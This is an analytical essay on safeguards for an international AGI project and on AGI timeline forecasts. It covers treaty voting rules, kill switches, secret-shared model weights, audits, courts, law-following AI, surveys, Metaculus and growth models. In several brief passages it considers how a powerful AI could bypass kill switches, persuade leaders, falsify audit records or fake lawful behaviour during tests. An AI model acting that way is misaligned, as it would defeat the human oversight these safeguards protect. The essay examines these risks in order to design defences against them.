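MacAskill's draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI shows how much the details of a fixed system can matter. Votes are allocated by equity. The United States holds 52% and the eight other founders hold 15% between them, while 10% is for countries that comply with the rules and 23% is for later investors. Ordinary matters need only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions include constraints on the AI's instructions, when to deploy a model, and any amendment to the treaty.

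The draft contains two different rules for major decisions. The summary requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The treaty text in Forethought's appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes. The discrepancy may be an oversight in what MacAskill presents as a rough sketch, but it could determine whether the United States needs anyone else's consent.

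Some of the equity carries no votes. Companies can buy part of the 23% but cannot vote with it, and it is unclear from the draft whether their shares still count towards the total. It is also unclear whether the 10% carries votes, because the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and many of the compliant countries would not be members.

| Shares that count | United States | United States and all other founders | Could the United States reach two-thirds alone? |
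|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 52% | 67% | No |
| All except the investors' 23% | 67.5% | 87% | Yes |
| All except the compliant countries' 10% | 57.8% | 74.4% | No |
| The founders' only | 77.6% | 100% | Yes |

If every share counts, the United States and all eight other founders together only just reach two-thirds. If those eight had equal stakes and one refused, the total would fall to 65.1%, and the United States would need support from elsewhere.

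If companies buy the whole 23% and those shares are excluded from the vote count, the United States has 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%. Under the appendix's rule, the United States could then rewrite the treaty alone. Under the summary's rule, it would need the support of five other founders, so any four of the others could block a change.

The United States would lose this advantage once other governments invested even a little. If they bought s of the 23 points, the American share would be

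52 ÷ (77 + s)

which is at least two-thirds only when s is 1 or less. If the compliant countries had no votes either, the limit would be 11. But investors buy their shares in stages, so at first nobody might own any of the 23%. The United States could therefore have its two-thirds at the very start, when the project was choosing a company to build the AGI and writing the constraints on its instructions.

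The founders could fix this by putting the six-founder rule in the treaty and requiring six founders to agree before anyone could change it. Existing organisations combine rules in this way. Posner's *Voting rules in international organizations* lists bodies that use supermajorities, sometimes with weighted votes, vetoes or separate chambers. At the International Monetary Fund, the United States has about 16.5% of the votes and the most important decisions need 85%, so it can block those decisions alone but needs many other countries to pass them. In the AGI project, the United States could always block a major decision and might sometimes be able to pass one alone.

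### Divided powers, auditors and courts

Voting rules restrain a body only if its staff carry out the result. To stop one person or faction from controlling everything, the body might also divide its powers, with one part running the AI, another inspecting it and a third judging disputes. Members could defeat this division by appointing allies to all three parts, and so could anyone who secretly controlled an AI system that all three used. The part that ran the AI would also become more powerful as the AI improved. The others could restrain it only while they controlled something it still needed, such as new chips.

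Outside auditors are meant to catch fraud and broken rules that insiders would rather hide. The UN's Oil-for-Food Programme let Iraq sell oil while under sanctions to pay for food and other humanitarian goods. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil, and more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's government. According to Buchanan and Keohane, the most damning charge is that neither the Security Council's oversight bodies nor the Secretary-General's office followed the UN's own accountability procedures. An independent inquiry published its findings in October 2005, after the programme had ended.

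A body can block an audit by withholding records. Buchanan and Keohane suggest treating persistent refusal to share them as evidence against the body, as a buyer distrusts a seller who won't let a mechanic examine a used car. They also think officials behave better when many outside groups each know a little, because the officials can't predict when someone will combine what the groups know. This works well for human rights and the environment, where many organisations collect evidence, but it would work less well for a secret AI project in a few guarded buildings.

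If the body had a large lead in AI, auditors might need AI as good as its own to understand what it was doing. If the body had a monopoly, they could get such AI only from the body itself. They could still check simpler things, such as whether the board approved a deployment, but only if the body's AI had not falsified the records.

Courts are meant to stop a body from breaking its own charter and to make it compensate people it harms. But international organisations are often immune from lawsuits. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and the epidemic killed about 10,000 people. American courts dismissed the victims' claims because of the UN's immunity. The treaty for an AI body would have to waive such immunity or create a special court.

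A powerful member could disable the court by refusing to appoint judges. The United States did this to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019. A court also relies on other people to enforce its rulings. If AI systems that obeyed only the director ran the body, he could ignore the court's rulings against him.

### Kill switches and split weights

Kill switches would let members act without waiting for a court. In MacAskill's plan, the leaders of all nine founding countries could shut down the project's data centres. This is meant to stop the United States from taking over the data centres once AGI exists. But the treaty text in the appendix omits both the switches and the plan to split up the model.

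In *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, which reproduces the draft with his notes, MacAskill (2026) concedes that the United States might not accept these switches. He mentions a milder version where each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. He has also become more hesitant about the whole project, partly because he now thinks it more likely that a software-driven intelligence explosion would be fairly mild.

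The milder version would be much weaker. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States, so if the other founders destroyed the rest, the American government would lose half of its computing power but keep the AI. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given model threefold a year, they would make up for that loss in under eight months, or in about three weeks if progress were ten times as fast.

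Whoever controlled the buildings could try to disable the full version by cutting the connection between a switch and the chips. A better design would have the chips stop unless members kept renewing their permission, so cutting the connection would shut them down. This design would not help if someone had already copied the model to other computers. A superintelligent system might also find a way to bypass the switch, or persuade leaders not to use it. The switches are therefore most useful early, when leaders would be least certain they need them.

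Splitting the encrypted model among the nine founders protects against theft, including theft by a member. Six of them would have to agree before anyone could unlock it. MacAskill suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, which the project could apply to the model's encryption key.

The method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Someone draws a random line that has height 7 at x = 0, such as

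y = 7 + 3x

and gives the three people the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can reconstruct the line and read off the 7. One person alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can have any height at x = 0. (Real systems use a form of arithmetic with a limited set of numbers, which makes this exactly true.) For six holders out of nine, the line becomes a curve with a fifth power of x, which takes six points to determine.

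This is one of the few safeguards that greater intelligence cannot defeat directly. Five parts contain no information about the key, so even a superintelligence could not calculate the key from them. It would have to steal a sixth part or persuade someone to hand one over.

But splitting the weights protects a model only while it is locked. The project has to unlock the model to use it, and whoever controls the computers then might copy it. Chips that decrypt the model only internally would make copying harder. Splitting the weights also doesn't stop the contractor's researchers from training a similar model elsewhere.

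The United States may object to this safeguard too. With 52% of the votes, it could never be outvoted by its partners on the board, but it would count as only one of nine founders in the decision to unlock the model. Six of its partners could therefore unlock the model against its wishes.

### Shared benefits and citizens' assemblies

Sharing the project's income is meant to give outsiders a reason not to attack it or race against it. But in the draft, the members decide by a two-thirds vote whether an outside country is in good standing, and a country that loses this status loses its share. Outsiders' share would therefore depend on the goodwill of the members they feared.

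Once the project had a large lead in AI, it could stop providing the benefits it had promised. The only benefits it could not take back would be those that countries already held and could use without it. For example, a published method for making a medicine would remain useful even if the project broke its promises. Countries could also insist on receiving factories or power stations, though a project with a decisive military advantage might be able to seize those.

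A citizens' assembly could give people in those countries some influence over the body's aims. Organisers choose members by lottery, who then hear evidence and debate before making recommendations. The assembly is meant to stop officials, governments and companies from settling everything among themselves. Nobody can lobby the members before the lottery, and they have no career in the organisation to protect. A worldwide assembly of 1,000 people would include about 42 Americans and more than 170 Indians.

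Citizens' assemblies have worked on difficult national questions. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a judge recommended allowing abortion in far more cases, and two-thirds of voters approved the change to the constitution the next year. A global assembly of 100 people discussed climate change in 2021, but governments had no duty to act on its conclusions.

A board could make an assembly powerless by ignoring it. President Macron of France promised to pass on the proposals of a citizens' convention on climate "without filter", but then rejected or weakened several. An assembly would have more influence if it could delay an irreversible decision or force the board to vote again in public. Its members would still depend on others for information, and a body with very persuasive AI could choose the experts, prepare the briefings and get the recommendations it wanted. The assembly would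 need its own staff and sources, and even these might not be enough against a superintelligence.

### A binding expiry date

An expiry date is meant to stop the founders' mistakes from becoming permanent. Buchanan and Keohane mention asking states to reaffirm a treaty periodically as one way to check that they still consent to it. The Intelsat for AGI treaty is an interim agreement, and its members would have to make permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

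The treaty defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. If members disagreed about whether the project had achieved AGI, an expert committee would decide. Whoever appointed the committee could therefore delay the start of the five years. The members could also extend the deadline by amending the treaty.

A more serious gap is that the draft does not specify what happens if the members have not agreed on a successor by the deadline. If the old terms continued, the United States could keep its majority by refusing every alternative. If the project dissolved, the founders might fight over its chips and models, and nobody would have clear responsibility for keeping the AI safe. The original Intelsat's members hoped to have permanent terms in force by 1970, but its interim terms continued until 1973. The delay did little harm because satellites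 were not about to make one member unbeatable.

A better default would let some powers expire and others continue. The project could lose the right to train or deploy new models, while its guards and safety staff kept working. The country that gained most from the old terms would then also lose something by delaying.

Even that deadline might come too late, because a project that gained a decisive strategic advantage in its second year could ignore a deadline in its fifth. The review would have to start sooner, perhaps when AI took over most of the work of AI research, and finish before the project trained a much stronger AI.

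### AI that refuses unlawful orders

The other safeguards all depend on someone outside the AI being able to restrain the person who commands it. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose also building a restraint into the AI. They want AI systems in government and other high-stakes work to serve the people they work for but refuse illegal orders. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical evaluation of the proposal, traces it to the old principle that people who act for someone else must still obey the law.

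Human officials sometimes refuse orders, and the proposal is meant to keep that safeguard when AI replaces them. An AI system that cared only about its employer's success would not fear prison the way an official might. O'Keefe and colleagues call such systems "AI henchmen".

One example is a prisoner who will lose his sight if he misses his medicine. A warden who wants to punish him forges a doctor's note to stop the treatment. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue him and will probably receive compensation. If the warden is an AI, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because American law does not treat the AI as a person, the state may have immunity, and the medical staff were deceived. An international body with the UN's immunity could also leave people it harmed with nobody to sue.

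Current AI systems can read laws and reason about them with some reliability, so engineers would not have to translate every law into code. Before using an AI system, governments could require proof that it reliably follows the law, and courts could cancel decisions made by systems that do not. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest chips that run only certified systems.

They are sceptical of a simpler alternative, keeping AI out of government. People may need trusted AI to oversee AI they do not trust, and a government that refused to use AI could fall behind its rivals. A central body would face both pressures.

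The body's AI would need to know which law to follow. O'Keefe and colleagues write mainly about the United States, which has a constitution and courts that interpret it. A new global body might have only a short treaty and no past rulings. One approach is to have the AI predict what a court would decide, assuming that no judge is bribed and no evidence is hidden. This approach gives little guidance on questions that no court will hear.

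Relying on a court also gives judges new power. If every AI system followed the latest ruling, one judge could change how all of them behave at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest having randomly chosen panels of judges decide disputes about the law for such systems. An AI body would also have to deny its director the final say on what the treaty means, because the director could otherwise make an order lawful by declaring it so.

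The laws themselves may be inadequate. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when people do them but damaging when AI does them at superhuman speed or scale. For example, large numbers of AI systems might learn to get around rules meant to stop people from manipulating financial markets. Many laws also depend on what someone intended, which is hard to establish for an AI. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naive to assume that the legal order will adapt to superintelligence on its own. Research on these problems is still early. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) records the discussions of more than forty scholars and claims no consensus.

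Of these safeguards, law-following AI could remain the most effective under a large lead, because a more capable system might be better at recognising and refusing an unlawful order. It works only if developers can reliably make AI follow the law, and if the AI isn't merely pretending to do so during tests. Anyone who can retrain the system can remove the restraint, so splitting the weights would help if six founders had to agree before anyone could change the model.

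The members could also change the law. In March 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's government the power to make laws without it. The vote reached the required two-thirds after the government had arrested or driven out the Communist deputies. An AI that checked only the final count, and not whether every elected member had been free to vote, would have accepted the result. But if the United States held 67.5% of the votes in the AGI project and the appendix's rule applied, it could lawfully amend the treaty to give itself complete control without keeping anyone from voting, and an AI that followed the law perfectly would obey.

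## What experts, surveys and forecasting platforms have predicted

Most of these safeguards would have to be in place before anyone gained a large lead in AI, so the body's founders need some idea of how long they have. People have been guessing for sixty years, but mostly about AGI, which leaves open whether an intelligence explosion would follow.

### The early dates

In his 1965 essay, Good called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine "within the twentieth century". No one had done so by 2000, which is evidence against his forecast but doesn't refute it, since he only called the outcome probable. The economist Herbert Simon was less cautious, writing in the same year that machines would be capable "within twenty years" of doing any work a man can do, a prediction that had proved false by 1985.

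Vinge's 1993 essay predicted that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years, so Vinge also gave fixed dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He expected the human era to end shortly after the event, so he was forecasting a singularity, not just AGI. The forecast is hard to score because "surprised" could mean that he gave dates outside this range a 5% chance or a 30% chance. Fisher and Severini note that in 1983 Vinge had been surer of the singularity than of the process leading to it, which he said "cannot yet be predicted".

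Kurzweil predicted two dates that people often confuse. He expects AI to reach the human level by 2029, and in 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would by then pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) puts the singularity itself in 2045, when he expected newly built machine intelligence to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence when he wrote the book. The dates are sixteen years apart because Kurzweil was extending a smooth curve, whereas someone who expected a fast intelligence explosion would put them much closer together.

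### A study of past predictions

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tried to find out whether people who make such predictions have any real knowledge of the subject. For *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), they used 257 statements about the future of AI, made since 1950 and collected by the organisation now called MIRI. They could reduce 95 of these to a single date for human-level AI. For each of the 95, they calculated how far ahead the predictor was looking, then compared experts with non-experts and old predictions with recent ones.

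Armstrong and Sotala found that more than a third of the predictors put human-level AI between 15 and 25 years away, which is near enough to be exciting but too far off for the predictions to be proved wrong soon. They could not tell experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from predictions that had already failed. They found no support for a popular joke that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying.

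The result about experts rested on a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, noticed that the published data had no column separating experts from non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person reached a prediction, with "expert authority" as one possible entry. An expert who had built a model could therefore count as a non-expert, while an amateur who quoted an expert could count as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed this was an error. When AI Impacts sorted the predictors by the work they did, people working specifically on AGI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers.

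The claim was still repeated after it was corrected. Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*, which covers a later survey, cites research from 2012 as finding that experts' long-term predictions were no more accurate than the public's. If that refers to Armstrong and Sotala's work, it also overstates what they did. Most of the predicted dates in their collection had not yet arrived, so they could only compare the predictions with one another. The clustering at 15 to 25 years doesn't depend on the faulty column and is still a good reason to distrust a forecast of "about twenty years" from someone who gives no argument for it.

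### The AI Impacts surveys

Such a collection includes only people who chose to predict in public, a weakness that surveys avoid. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) traces these surveys back to 1972, when Donald Michie polled people at a lecture series in London. Most expected something like human-level machine intelligence to take fifty years or longer, which has held up much better than Simon's prediction of twenty years.

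AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first round, in which Grace's team invited 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading conferences, and 352 responded. From 2023 the team invited about 20,000 people who had published at six venues. It pays respondents and keeps the invitation vague so that it doesn't hear only from people with strong views on AI risk.

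The main survey question is about high-level machine intelligence, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Other respondents, chosen at random, are asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions concern feasibility, not adoption. The latest round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the respondents had answered in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the dates they predicted.

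| Year of survey | Respondents | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

In 2016, researchers forecast that AI would be able to do every task in 45 years, or around 2061. By 2024 the forecast was 18 years, or around 2042. Most of that 19-year shift came in the year after ChatGPT's release.

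The gap in the last column is much harder to explain. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task a surgeon does could do the surgeon's job. Full automation of occupations should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, but in every survey respondents predicted it would come more than half a century later. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual need have contradicted himself, but the two groups' forecasts cannot both be right.

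Wording the question in terms of occupations rather than tasks moved the forecast far more than the arrival of ChatGPT did, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. They note that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after several others, on truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. Respondents also had to name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated, and having just thought about that job may have made the automation of all jobs seem very distant.

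Smaller changes in how the question is asked also affect the answers. Half the respondents in each round estimate how many years it will take for an event to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The other half estimate its chance within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023, the answers given in years implied a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years, while the answers given as probabilities implied a 50% chance within 34. The published date of 2047 combines both sets of answers. Nobody has shown which format gives better forecasts.

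A third approach asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered since they entered it, rather than when it would get there. An estimate of a third in ten years, for example, implies twenty more at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, close to the answer for tasks and far below the 93 years for occupations. That is some reason to take the earlier dates more seriously, though it assumes that researchers can tell how far they still have to go.

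Survey analysts have to turn thousands of answers into one year. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that they fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. Combining the answers differently can change the result a lot. In a 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that, within 50 years, a single AI system could do 99% of the tasks people are paid for. The mean answer was 106 years because a few people gave very distant dates.

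In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace writes that people should treat the forecasts as rough estimates. She defends them by arguing that governments are betting on some guess about the future whatever they do, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than an unstated guess.

### From AGI to a singularity

None of the dates in the table is for a singularity. Machines could do every task better than people and still improve only gradually, so AI Impacts asks separately about what would happen next.

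In 2023, the median survey respondent gave about an even chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. In that argument, AI does nearly all research and, in under five years, makes technical progress more than ten times faster. Respondents were more cautious when asked about particular periods. The median chance they gave of a dramatic speed-up in technology was 20% within two years of high-level machine intelligence and 80% within thirty. For AI vastly better than people at every profession, the median was 10% within two years and 60% within thirty.

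If high-level machine intelligence arrived in 2047, the median respondent would therefore have thought vastly superhuman AI unlikely by 2049 but more likely than not by 2077. These answers had hardly changed since 2016, when only the last median was different, at 50% instead of 60%. So researchers now expected high-level machine intelligence 14 years earlier, but were not much more likely to expect an intelligence explosion afterwards.

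Older surveys also put a long interval between human-level AI and superintelligence. In a survey that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013 (*Future progress in artificial intelligence*, 2025), the median respondent expected high-level machine intelligence in 2040 and superintelligence within another 30 years. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who thought this alarmist, asked fellows of the main American AI society when they expected superintelligence. About two-thirds of those who replied chose "more than 25 years" and a quarter chose "never". A forecast of superintelligence in 2070 would be consistent with the median answer in the first survey and the majority answer in the second, though people read the two surveys as opposed.

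By October 2026, 26.2% of the 103 researchers surveyed by the news site Cybernews thought that AI capable of improving itself with little human help already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. 22.3% said AGI existed, and 5.9% said superintelligence did. With so few respondents, the difference between the first two figures could easily be due to chance. About a quarter of respondents believed self-improving AI was already here while others were still forecasting its arrival, so they can hardly all have meant the same thing by it.

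### Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute

Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts and build a track record, deals with the problem of definitions by listing exact conditions. Its question on "weakly general" AI requires one system that can pass a form of Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The conditions in its question on the "first general AI system" are harder to meet. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with expert judges, answer exam questions across many subjects, write programs and direct a robot to assemble a model car.

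In July 2026, the site's list of AGI questions showed forecast dates of August 2028 for the weaker system and October 2032 for the stronger, each from nearly 2,000 forecasters. The forecast for the stronger system had moved from about 2031 in early 2025 to about 2033 by the end of that year, before becoming somewhat earlier again.

Exact conditions make a forecasting question possible to settle, but they can fail to track how useful an AI is for research. An AI could do most of Anthropic's research and still not count as AGI on Metaculus because nobody had connected it to a robot to assemble a model car. An intelligence explosion could then begin before Metaculus announced that AGI had arrived. Another AI might meet every condition and be of little use to a researcher.

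The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better forecasts, runs monthly surveys of a panel of computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). It also surveys superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported a median date for AGI of 2050 among the panel and 2047 among the superforecasters.

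That is eighteen years after the Metaculus date, but the definition is much more demanding. AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly not physical, and most of the panel must agree that it does. The 2050 date also applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Someone who held both of these views would give AGI by 2050 a chance of

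0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

or 40%, so this person's own even-odds date would be later than 2050.

When the institute launched the panel in 2025, it misreported one of the forecasts. Experts had predicted what share of the panel would later choose "rapid" to describe AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes prize-winning novels and compresses years of research into days. The average prediction was 23%, which the post *Introducing LEAP* presented as a 23% chance of the scenario happening. That share is not a probability, because an expert who was certain that exactly 23% would choose "rapid" would also be certain that most would not. The institute corrected the post after readers pointed out the error.

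The main current forecasts, then, measure quite different things.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Even-odds date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weaker question | One system passes four fairly modest tests | 2028 |
| Metaculus, stronger question | One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | 2032 |
| AI Impacts, tasks | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
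| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI beats top professionals at all mainly non-physical work, and most of the panel agrees | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | Machines can do every job better and more cheaply | 2098 |

Differing definitions cannot explain the whole spread in predicted dates. The institute's definition of AGI excludes physical work such as plumbing, so it should be easier to meet than one that requires machines to do every task. Yet its experts gave a later date than the AI Impacts respondents. The two groups were made up of different people, who answered about a year and a half apart.

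### Who answers

People who are enthusiastic about AI are often the most willing to answer surveys about it. The computer scientist Toby Walsh pointed out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only 29 of the 170 people in Müller and Bostrom's survey came from their list of the hundred most cited AI authors. Another 72 had attended a conference on AGI. Few people who think AGI is centuries away go to such a conference, and this group predicted the earliest dates.

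Gruetzemacher and colleagues measured the same effect in 2018, when they surveyed people at two general AI conferences and one on human-level AI. About half of those they approached at the human-level AI conference completed the survey, compared with 37.5% at the general ones. After allowing for job, region and sex, they found that people at the human-level AI conference predicted earlier dates for every level of automation.

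Non-experts sometimes predict earlier dates than experts do. Walsh surveyed two groups of AI and robotics specialists, whose median dates for high-level machine intelligence were 2065 and 2061. He also surveyed people who had been reading online about an AI that beat professional poker players, and their median was 2039. If AGI comes in the 2030s, the non-experts will have been closer than the specialists, though perhaps without good reasons for their estimate.

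AI Impacts has done more than most to check for non-response bias. It looked up details of many researchers who did not answer its 2023 survey and found that researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely to take part as the average. Respondents from this group tended to expect high-level machine intelligence sooner, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

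A shortage of respondents from the leading AI companies may matter more. The survey draws on people who publish at academic venues, where those companies now publish less. Portfolio reports that their staff were probably under-represented in the 2024 round, which only about 10% of those invited answered. These staff have seen unreleased models and know how much of their own work AI already does.

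### Incentives

They also have the most to gain from a particular answer. A company raising tens of billions of dollars benefits if investors expect AGI within a few years. Campaigners for a ban get more attention if the danger is close, and an academic whose methods have gone out of fashion may prefer to hear that the current ones will fail. Their forecasts can match their interests without anyone lying, because people tend to end up in jobs that suit their beliefs and to spend their days with colleagues who share them.

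According to Portfolio, the institute's median expert expects considerably less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. The company heads' higher forecasts could reflect salesmanship or inside knowledge, and an outsider can't easily tell which. The best test would be to compare what company heads say in public with what they tell their own boards.

Anonymous surveys remove most of these pressures, but also the reward for effort. A respondent who answers 2040 after ten seconds' thought gets the same payment as one who spent a month on the question. Metaculus rewards accuracy with a public record, but a volunteer who predicts that AGI will arrive in 2032 has to wait years for any credit.

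### How shorter forecasts turned out

Forecasts about particular tests can be checked much sooner, and on several well-known tests experts expected slower progress than actually occurred. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025.

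The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel made a similar mistake about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Later scores could be lower because the problems change each quarter.

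Other forecasters did better in a survey run at the start of 2025 by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI to the public. It asked people to predict the year's AI progress, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses the results. Taken together, their predictions of AI test scores were about right. They underestimated how much AI companies would earn and overestimated how much the public would care about AI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. They were predicting only a year ahead, and people who volunteer for such a survey probably follow AI closely.

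Researchers have also sometimes predicted progress too early. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts from 2016 and 2023 for the same 18 tasks and found that 15 had moved later. Forecasts for three of the four occupations they asked about had also moved later. The forecast for AI researcher, the job that matters most for an intelligence explosion, had moved earlier.

Experts have underestimated AI's test scores, but this doesn't mean everyone should move their date for AGI forward. A test has a fixed set of problems with known answers, so developers can train for it. AGI requires competence at everything, including work that nobody has managed to turn into a test. Experts could keep underestimating test scores and still be too optimistic about progress on work that tests don't cover.

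AGI itself will not provide much feedback either. A weather forecaster finds out every day whether it rained, and can learn within a year whether it rains on 70% of the days when she says 70%. But AGI will arrive for the first time only once. Suppose one person gives it a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and another gives it 60%. If it has not arrived by then, the first person will have given the actual outcome twice the probability that the second did (80% against 40%), and if it has, the second will have given it three times the probability that the first did (60% against 20%). Either person could easily do better by luck, and the result would be little evidence of who was right about the intelligence explosion.

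## Why trend lines and growth models disagree about the date

Forecasters who extend a curve have to show their data and formula, so other people can find the mistakes, while survey respondents rarely have to explain the dates they give. The date predicted by one famous curve-based forecast arrived in November 2026.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in the journal *Science*. They fitted a formula to 24 estimates of the world's population, going back to the time of Christ:

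N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87, the divisor approaches zero and the predicted population approaches infinity. The date had a margin of error of plus or minus five and a half years, so the choice of Friday the thirteenth was a joke. Time reported that von Foerster didn't expect an infinite population and meant the equation as a warning.

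Von Foerster's formula fitted two thousand years of estimates with a typical error of about 7%, and its reasoning was sensible. Fruit flies in a bottle compete for food, so crowding slows their population growth, but people can cooperate, and a larger population may find better ways to feed and protect itself, which raises its growth rate. Under exponential growth every doubling takes the same time, whereas on von Foerster's curve each doubling takes about half the time left before doomsday.

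The curve also forecast population well for decades after publication. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* entitled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms found in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to the date.

| Year | Population by the formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
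|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |

The formula failed because people changed their behaviour. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that the population had grown because more children survived, but once parents could expect their children to live, they had fewer. Contraception and the move to cities lowered birth rates further. The formula required annual population growth of 1.5% in 1960 and 2.7% in 1990, but the real rate peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and then fell. The growth rate was therefore already falling about thirty years before the total population dropped below the formula's curve. The UN now expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

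### How one small number sets the date

Many growth models of AI use the same kind of equation:

dx/dt = k·x^(1+e)

Here x is whatever is growing, such as the quality of AI software, and k sets the initial speed. The exponent e measures how strongly progress speeds up further progress. If e is zero, growth is exponential. If e is above zero, the growth rate rises as x rises. Dividing both sides by x^(1+e) and integrating gives

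x^(−e) = x₀^(−e) − e·k·t

where x₀ is the starting value. When the right-hand side reaches zero, x is infinite, which happens after 1/(e·k·x₀^e) years. For von Foerster's population curve, e was about 1.

The next table takes x₀ = 1 and k = 0.5 a year.

| e | x after two years | Years until x is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 2.59 | Never |
| 0 | 2.72 | Never |
| 0.1 | 2.87 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.05 | 10 |
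| 0.5 | 4.00 | 4 |

After two years, someone who could measure x only to within 10% couldn't tell the first four rows apart, yet the dates in those rows include both "never" and "in ten years". Nothing real becomes infinite, so the equation must stop being true by the date it gives at the latest, but x could grow enormously before then.

### Estimating the feedback in AI research

Nobody can observe e directly. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate whether e is above zero by breaking the feedback into parts. They ask how much faster AI software would improve if it were already 1% more efficient. If the answer is more than 1%, progress accelerates without extra people or chips, which corresponds to e above zero.

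Better software affects later progress in two ways. It usually makes the next improvement harder to find. It also makes AI models more capable, so they can help more with research. For the second effect to win, the product of three numbers must be greater than 1:

- the return to research, or how fast software improves compared with how fast research effort grows
- the gain in research effort from a model that is one point more capable
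- the number of points of capability gained when software efficiency improves by a given proportion

Cunningham and colleagues put the first number at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both grown roughly threefold a year. They put the third at about 6.5, measuring capability with Epoch AI's index, which combines many test scores. The second number must therefore be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research more than about 15% more productive.

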